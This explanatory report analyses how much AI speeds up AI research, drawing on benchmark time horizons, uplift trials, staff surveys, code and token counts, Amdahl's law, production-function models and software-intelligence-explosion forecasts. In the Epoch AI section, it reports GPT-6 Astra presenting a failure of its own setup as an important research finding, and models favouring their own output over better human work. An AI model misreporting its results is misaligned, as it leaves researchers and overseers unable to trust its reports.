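The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that judgement is improving along with other skills. Owen and Bye's test, in which models had to devise a training technique by themselves, indicates how much judgement still has to improve.

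### Why benchmarks run ahead of the workplace

The best-known outside measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

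Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. For Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of this type that take a person 12 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner. People often misread it to mean that the model can work for 12 hours without a break, or do any job that takes a person a day and a half.

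METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post on the updated data, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Commenters on the post were doubtful, and some suspected that noise had inflated the latest estimates at the 50% success threshold. At the stricter 80% threshold, the newest models looked much closer to a steady trend.

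The measure is also running out of hard tasks. Most of the original ones took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. Longer tasks would help, but finding out how long each one takes requires paying skilled people to work on it for weeks.

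These horizons are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's experience. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on METR tasks that take people at least 16 hours. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Differences between the two companies' models are unlikely to explain such a large gap on their own. A METR task contains everything the model needs, and a program usually checks the answer, whereas much of the work inside a company is "messy" in Toner and colleagues' sense. OpenAI's measure is also stricter, because a task no longer counts as unaided once a person intervenes, even if the agent might have recovered.

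Automatic checks also miss faults that matter to the people who use the work. On 18 real tasks from two large software projects, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote working code that developers could not easily use as it stood, because it had too few tests, poor formatting or low overall quality. The problem persisted in newer models. In a March 2026 note on its research page, METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' solutions that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

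Epoch AI graded AI models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, running pilot experiments, analysing data and designing graphics. Reviewers scored each result by hand against the requirements they would apply to an employee. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two new ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the full standard on any task.

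The agents made errors that a researcher would have to catch. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for plans to have agents check each other.

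A model can average 82% without fully completing any task, because full completion means meeting every requirement. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements vary in difficulty and are not independent, but a steady improvement in quality can still produce a sudden jump in the number of jobs that people hand over completely. Epoch has already seen this happen once, with a basic chart-making task. It removed the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

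### Trials with and without AI

Even an agent that doesn't meet the full standard may save time, since correcting a good draft can be quicker than starting from nothing. The most direct test is to let people use AI for some tasks but not others and compare how long the tasks take.

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (as restated in METR 2026).

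The trial provides little evidence about today's agents, which are far more capable than the tools of early 2025. It still matters because developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but developers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by about 50%.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial of the same design. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 software repositories. This time AI seemed to speed up the work. The returning developers needed 18% less time with AI, a speed-up factor of 1.22, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The new developers needed 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

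METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to holding back some tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another did none of the tasks METR assigned to the no-AI group. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

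Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most can make the measured speed-up too low. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to two hours each and the other eight to nine hours each, so the whole list takes 76 hours instead of 100, a speed-up factor of 1.32. If the developer leaves out the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the eight tasks in the trial take 72 hours instead of 80, and METR measures a factor of 1.11.

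Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Developers would start an agent on one task and work on another while it ran, so a task could take all afternoon but need only ten minutes of the developer's attention. For these reasons METR treats the second trial as very weak evidence about the size of the gain, though it thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before.

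The main reason people refuse to take part in studies of AI's effect on research speed is that they might have to work without AI. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot compared the models only on a task with a clear score, and it didn't measure how much time either model saves over working without AI.

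### What researchers say about their own output

Because trials are difficult, companies mostly ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that people misjudge their own speed. But it still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times as fast.

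For researchers to produce four times as much on the same projects, AI has to remove three quarters of the hours each piece of work takes. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, that would be enough only for people who used to spend at least three quarters of their week coding. Either AI was also saving these researchers a lot of time on other work, such as finding faults and analysing results, or many respondents were answering a different question from the one Anthropic asked. If they overestimated as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the true factor would be about 2.7. That figure only indicates how large a correction might be, because there is no strong reason to expect the same error from different people with much better tools.

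METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the wording of the questions and the small number of possible answers, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

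That survey was used as evidence that AI could do too little to be dangerous, and the March poll was used as evidence that it could do a great deal. Both have the same weaknesses. A sample of 130 does much to fix the first weakness, but asking more people doesn't help if most of them err in the same direction.

Other surveys give lower numbers. In May 2026, METR reported a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate of the change in the value of their work with AI was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain is even this large. The survey asked about value separately from speed because the two can differ, as METR's account of its design (2026) explains. People may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were never a priority, so their speed increases more than the value of their work. AI can also let people take on more valuable work, a gain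 that comparing speeds may miss.

For its November report, OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would accept losing 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. If output is proportional to headcount, a team with agents and 60% of its people produces as much as the full team without agents, so each person is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. By the same reasoning, the agents are worth about as much as having 1.4 times the compute. Both numbers would be lower if the last people or chips a team adds contribute less than the first. The choice was hypothetical, but people probably think harder about giving up colleagues than about how productive they feel.

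### Tokens, lines of code and work nobody would have done

Most of the figures that companies can count automatically measure activity, even though they look firmer than surveys. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures running time. Agents, often several at once, ran for a combined 24.8 hours for every eight hours that a person worked. This doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people. The total includes time that agents spend waiting for a program to finish or repeating a failed fix, and it would fall if a new model did the same work in half the time.

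Spending and token counts are similarly flawed as measures of productivity. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, based on the list prices OpenAI charges customers. These researchers are very unlikely to have become 50 times as productive in seven months, or four times as productive in two. OpenAI notes that part of the growth in spending may come from a switch to more expensive models and from changes in how the agents behave.

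Merged code is a little closer to finished work, because someone has accepted it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. An AI model may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and some of the code does things that nobody would have bothered with before.

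Even perfect records of time saved can overstate the value of AI's work, because AI may do tasks that no one would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

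METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) makes the problem precise by separating three measures of the gain, or "uplift", from AI:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can now do the mix of work they did before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present mix of work would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth.

METR shows that the gain in value should normally lie between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. The researcher from the start of the report spent eight hours of a 40-hour week coding before AI made coding ten times as fast. The old week's work now takes 32.8 hours, so uplift on old tasks is 1.22. If the researcher still codes for eight hours a week, they produce ten times as much code. Without AI, that code would take 80 hours and the other work 32, so the new week's work would take 112 hours, and uplift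 on new tasks is 2.8.

The gain in value depends on how useful the extra code is. If 1% more code makes the week's work worth 0.2% more (an elasticity of 0.2), ten times as much code makes it worth about 1.58 times as much (10^0.2).

| Measure | Calculation | Speed-up factor for the researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old tasks | 40 / 32.8 | 1.22 |
| Value | 10^0.2 | 1.58 |
| New tasks | 112 / 40 | 2.8 |

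So three people could study the same researcher, make no mistakes, and report gains of 22%, 58% and 180%. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases where uplift on new tasks is far greater than uplift in value. The 800 fixes look like an example.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of productivity from the eightfold rise in code. In a July 2026 note listed by METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this rise implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. In the simple model above, eight times as much code doubles the value of the work if the elasticity is one third, because 8^(1/3) is 2. With an elasticity of one fifth, the value rises only about 1.5 times. The result also assumes that a line of code is as good as it was in 2024.

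Quality is the hardest part to observe, because a flaw may cause extra work only months later, often for someone else. Many at Anthropic thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. People also make mistakes. Anthropic had Claude review past changes to its code and estimated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. A fair comparison would have to count the faults in both kinds of code and the time people spend finding and fixing them.

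### What a good measurement would need

A useful measurement has to use tasks that researchers chose before they knew whether they could use AI. Developers in METR's trial chose tasks this way in 2025, but by 2026 they were choosing them with the trial in mind. A company could avoid that problem by drawing jobs at random from its existing plans, including the vague and tedious ones. To estimate uplift on old tasks, the sample should keep the same mix of work as before AI. To estimate the gain in value, the company would need people to judge what each result was worth without knowing which projects used AI.

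METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, and METR could compare a whole week's output, which would make it easier to account for agents that run in parallel. But some developers would have to work without AI for a while, so keen AI users would be even less willing to join, and METR would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

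The measurement should cover all the human time a project takes, including writing instructions, reviewing results and fixing faults after it has supposedly finished. It should also record the cost of the agents. A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day is using computing power that could have gone to experiments, and a trial that ignored this would credit AI with the effect of a larger budget.

Transcripts of agents' work can fill some of the gaps, since they already exist and cover everyone who uses an agent. Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 transcripts from METR's own technical staff to see whether they could replace a trial. The method can at best give an upper limit on the gain, because it relies on the assumption that people would have done all the same work without AI. Outsiders also need permission to see such records and to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of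 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's overall pace, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A trial inside a company could be small if the staff estimates are even roughly right. A fourfold speed-up would cut the time for a task by 75%. METR's trial detected a 19% change with 16 developers, so it would easily have detected a cut that large. The main drawback would be lost work. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, 16 people who gave it up for a week would lose about 12 person-weeks of AI-assisted output.

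## How bottlenecks turn faster tasks into a smaller research speed-up

Even exact figures for the time AI saves on each task would not show how much faster research goes, because some steps hardly speed up and experiments need computing power.

Amdahl's law deals with the slow steps. It divides the time for each part of a job by that part's own speed-up factor and adds up what remains:

speed-up = 1 / (s₁/g₁ + s₂/g₂ + ...)

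Each *s* is a part's share of the original time, and each *g* is how many times faster that part now goes. Take a research cycle, from having an idea to finding out whether it works, that used to last 100 hours:

| Part of the cycle | Hours before | Speed-up factor | Hours with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Analysing results | 20 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Waiting for experiments and deciding what to do | 40 | 1 | 40 |
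| Whole cycle | 100 | 1.97 | 50.7 |

The whole cycle goes about twice as fast. Averaging the three factors, weighted by their shares of the time, would wrongly give a factor of 5.

Waiting and deciding took 40% of the old cycle and take 79% of the new one, so speeding up coding further would help little. Instant coding would raise the overall speed-up factor only to 2.14, and making analysis instant too would raise it to 2.5. Making waiting and deciding 1.5 times as fast would help more, raising the factor to 2.7 with no further change to coding or analysis.

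Better AI can therefore help in two ways, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models separately. AI can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more of the work it already does, or more capable, so that fewer tasks are left for people. Only greater capability raises the highest possible speed-up. If AI took over 20 of the 40 hours in the example and did them almost instantly, that maximum would rise from 2.5 to 5.

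### When researchers change what they do

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Researchers can get a larger speed-up than it predicts by changing that mix, for instance by starting a second project while the first experiment runs.

Kwa (2026) estimated how much bottlenecks matter from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because even instant coding would only double the time available for everything else. The eightfold rise suggests that researchers can use extra code without a matching increase in other work.

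In Kwa's main models, the eightfold rise makes each researcher about 2.8 times as productive. This result barely depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If extra code is a poor replacement, coding must have become about 23 times as fast to explain the rise, which leaves researchers far more time for other work. If it is a good replacement, coding is only about five times as fast, but researchers now spend most of their time coding.

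The estimate is more sensitive to how much each line of code accomplishes. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that correcting for about this much extra code would lower the gain to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the modelling.

### How labour and experiment compute combine

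A faster researcher with the same number of chips can soon have more ideas than the chips can test. Economists estimate this effect with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the inputs are research labour and experiment compute, and the output is the pace of research.

In a Cobb-Douglas function, the simplest common choice, a 1% increase in an input raises output by a fixed percentage, however plentiful that input already is. Extra labour always helps, although each doubling of labour takes twice as many additional hours as the last.

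The other common choice is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which can represent inputs that are easy or hard to substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a company trying to minimize its costs would raise its compute per researcher if researchers became 1% more expensive relative to compute. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of exactly 1.

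If *L* is labour and *E* is experiment compute, both measured relative to their level without AI, and the two have equal weight, the formulas are

Cobb-Douglas: R = L^0.5 × E^0.5

CES: R = (0.5 L^ρ + 0.5 E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *R* is the speed-up factor for research as a whole and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the second formula becomes

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E)

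This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with experiments as the half of the work that does not get faster. Holding experiment compute fixed gives these results:

| Labour multiplied by | Research speed-up, σ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

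Doubling labour speeds up research by about the same amount whichever function is used, but multiplying labour by ten makes research either less than twice as fast or more than four times as fast, depending on the function. Evidence from the years when AI helped only a little therefore does little to show which function is right.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to the elasticity. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptics' version of the argument using economists' estimates of ρ, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15 (elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87). With equal weights, the highest possible speed-up ranges from about 2 to about 100. Labour and compute are complements at both ends of this range, so a compute bottleneck doesn't by itself rule out research becoming dozens of times as fast.

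### From code to capabilities

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from April 2026 by an AI safety organisation, uses a Cobb-Douglas function with slightly more weight on labour:

research speed-up = labour speed-up^0.55 × compute growth^0.45

The post then assumes that better algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third, which AI help with research leaves unchanged. Applied to Kwa's 2.8, the formulas turn a very large increase in code into a much smaller gain in capabilities:

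| What speeds up or grows | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 |
| A researcher's output | 2.8 |
| Algorithmic research as a whole | 1.8 |
| AI capabilities | 1.5 |

Forecasters who use the same formula can still disagree if they mean different things by a doubling. Labour has to go 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research, but 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of capability gains, because research must then also make up for training compute that grows no faster than before.

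"Labour" can also mean either faster workers or more of them. Redwood Research's formula applies to people who do everything faster, including thinking and meetings. Adding people helps less than the same increase in speed, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. A thousand agents working side by side may add much less than a thousand times one agent's contribution.

Agents also use chips that could have run experiments. If a company moves a fifth of its experiment compute to its agents, research slows by about 10% by the formula (0.8^0.45 ≈ 0.90), and the agents have to make up that loss before there is any net speed-up.

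### An attempt to measure substitution

One could in principle estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from companies' past decisions. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more compute per researcher companies should have bought in response.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. They estimated how strongly compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of compute, and found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labor easy substitutes.

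As the best models grow, testing an idea at close to full size takes more compute, so a fixed number of chips can run fewer realistic tests. Whitfill and Wu therefore re-estimated the elasticity using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of raw compute, and got −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

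With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour makes research 4.6 times as fast under the first estimate, and no faster if the elasticity is zero. The results differ so much because the price of raw compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

The data cannot show which definition is better. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 90% share for experiments at the same company in the same year, which would make the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

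This assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate. It makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, although the point was to see how companies vary that number. The regression also has training compute on both sides, since research compute is training compute divided by three, so a close fit is not evidence that the model is right.

The first estimate also has problems. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements rather than substitutes. With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.89 gives a 2.9-fold speed-up, close to the Cobb-Douglas result. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings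 inconclusive in their 2026 paper.

### Whether experiments and judgement hold research back

Interviews with AI researchers give some support to the view that compute is the main limit. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought interviewed researchers about an imagined scenario with abundant AI labour. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not bring enormous speed-ups.

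Small experiments may not adequately replace large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. A small test could make such a change look worthless. If these changes matter most, a company can't find them just by running thousands of small tests.

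The other scarce input is judgement about which experiments are worth running. Cunningham and colleagues list a "lack of taste" among the reasons AI might help with only some parts of research. In an April 2026 document that Kwa quotes, Anthropic wrote that its acceleration was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. Claude's weak results against Anthropic researchers' better decisions also suggest that AI helps less with judgement.

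Better judgement about which experiments to run can reduce the number of chips a laboratory needs. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month. Bugs ruin 20 of them, and one in ten of the remaining 80 produces something useful, so the laboratory gets eight useful results. If AI writes ten times as many proposals but the laboratory chooses among them no better than before, it still gets eight.

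AI could raise that number without new chips. Catching every bug before launch would give ten useful results. Also choosing better experiments, so that 15% succeed instead of 10%, would give 15. If the laboratory could also test each idea at half the size without losing reliability, it could run twice as many experiments and get 30 useful results, almost four times the original number. Stopping hopeless runs early, or answering two questions with one run, would add more.

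Whitfill and Wu say labour might replace compute mainly through careful design and selection of experiments. AI already seems able to do some of this. OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring training runs, and monitoring can stop a broken run before it wastes more compute. But AI also makes mistakes that waste compute, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

These savings have limits. Removing every bug in the example helps by only a quarter, and researchers can shrink tests only while the results still predict what happens at full size. Labour may therefore replace compute quite easily at first and less easily later, in which case no constant elasticity fits the whole range. Redwood Research trusts its formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

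Estimates of the speed-up if AI did all the research still vary widely. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software progress would initially be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The estimate draws on surveys of researchers, a list of specific things such an AI could do and a Cobb-Douglas model. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even the median speed-up of 8 times would be impossible.

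The most recent outside evidence favours those who expect few bottlenecks soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The finding could also hold even if research depends heavily on compute. Kwa calculates that if a company's compute triples in a year, that growth alone multiplies its research input by about 1.6. A company buying chips at this rate might see no shortage, even if its research would slow sharply without them.

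### Working backwards from faster progress

The calculations so far work from tasks to capabilities. In November 2026, Cotra worked in the opposite direction, starting from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra asked how much AI must be speeding up the researchers if it caused the acceleration.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and training compute has not sped up. Algorithmic research must therefore go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
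2. Labour is only one input to research. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights and no extra compute, research speeds up by the square root of the labour speed-up, so labour must go 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour, so Cotra puts today's requirement at about 10 times.

The result of the first step depends little on the exact share of progress that comes from algorithms. If that share is *a*, research has to go 1 + 1/*a* times as fast to double total progress, which is 2.5 times if the share is two thirds and 3 times if it is half. The answers are almost the same if training compute grows 3.3 times a year and algorithmic efficiency grows between three and ten times, the range Cunningham and colleagues report. The assumed acceleration in total progress matters more. METR's estimate of it falls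 to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica. With a share of two thirds, research would then have to go only 1.6 times as fast, and labour about 2.6 times as fast.

The second step is much less secure, because it depends on both the weight of labour and the supply of chips. The table shows how fast labour must go for a doubling of capability progress, if research has to go 2.5 times as fast and diminishing returns play no part:

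| Production function | Experiment compute | Labour speed-up needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.7 | On its old trend | 3.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.55 | On its old trend | 5.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.5 | On its old trend | 6.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.3 | On its old trend | 21 |
| CES, equal weights, σ = 0.5 | On its old trend | Impossible |
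| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.55 | 1.5 times its old trend | 3.8 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.55 | Rises as much as labour | 2.5 |

Redwood Research prefers an elasticity of 0.55 but considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.5, research could at most double in speed with the same supply of chips. If capability progress did double in speed, it would mean the elasticity is higher, experiment compute grew faster than before, or something else contributed.

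*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that experiment compute did grow faster. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. The two exponents in Redwood Research's formula add up to one, so if the company raises compute in proportion to labour, research speeds up as much as labour does. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and 55% of that is 44%, so Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half.

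Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from the company's incentives, but chips are hard to get quickly because experiments compete for them with training runs and paying customers. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. One could also argue that AI deserves credit for the whole gain, since the extra chips became worth using only because AI supplied more ideas to test. The distinction between AI's contribution and that of the extra chips still matters for a forecast, because the part of the gain that depends on extra chips will stop growing if the supply of chips does.

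Diminishing returns surely raise the requirement, as Cotra says in the third step, but how much they raise it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long the acceleration has lasted. Raising it from 4–9 to about 10 is a judgement, which Cotra calls very uncertain.

Direct evidence on researchers' speed is the best check on the result. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, but people have badly overestimated their own speed before. In April, Redwood Research's best guess for Anthropic was only about 1.55 times. Reaching 10 times by October would require the speed-up to grow more than sixfold in about six months.

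A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reach by speeding up individual tasks. By this, Cotra means that researchers do everything ten times as fast. Waiting for experiments doesn't count, because the formula treats it as compute. Suppose that 25 of the 40 unchanged hours in the research cycle were spent waiting and 15 deciding. The researcher's own work would then fall from 75 hours to 25.7, a speed-up of 2.9. Even if decisions took no time, the speed-up would be only 7. To reach 10 with the same mix of work, AI would have to speed up analysis and judgement nearly as much as it speeds up coding.

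## When faster research keeps accelerating and when it fades

Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a speed-up may not last. Better AI adds research effort, but each improvement takes more effort than the last. If AI adds effort faster than the work gets harder, progress keeps accelerating even with the same staff and chips. Otherwise the speed-up fades, though it may bring AGI a good deal closer first.

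### Diminishing returns

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with the progress it produced in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Sunehag's summary, effort rose and research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. In the best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the mid-2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

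Jones had published a model of this in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues start from it. In symbols,

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where *A* is the level of technology (for AI, algorithmic efficiency), *L* is research labour and dA/dt is the rate of improvement. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a constant staff could keep up the same percentage growth for ever. If β is above zero, growth slows unless the research effort keeps growing.

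Not every feedback loop has to fade. Over the period that Bloom and co-authors studied, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density. If chips could have done the research themselves, each doubling of density would have added far more research effort than the next doubling required.

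### The return to software research

Eth and Davidson use *r* for the equivalent number in AI software, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. In the Jones model with steadily growing effort, *r* is λ/β.

The simplest case to work out is one in which AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling, so the work per doubling grows by that factor too. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work, each doubling takes

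2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.2, the work grows 1.78 times while the workforce doubles, so the next doubling takes 0.89 times as long. With *r* at 0.8, the work grows 2.38 times and the next doubling takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | First three doublings (months) | Doublings after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
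| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

After one year the three cases are nearly identical. After four, software is about 40 times as efficient in the slowest case and about 240,000 times in the fastest. A constant *r* of 1.2 would give infinitely many doublings within 55 months, but *r* must fall as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to lie just above the first AI systems that can automate the research.

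A high *r* alone is not enough to keep progress accelerating if people do the research. With a constant human staff and an *r* of 1.2, successive doublings would take 6, 10.7 and 19 months.

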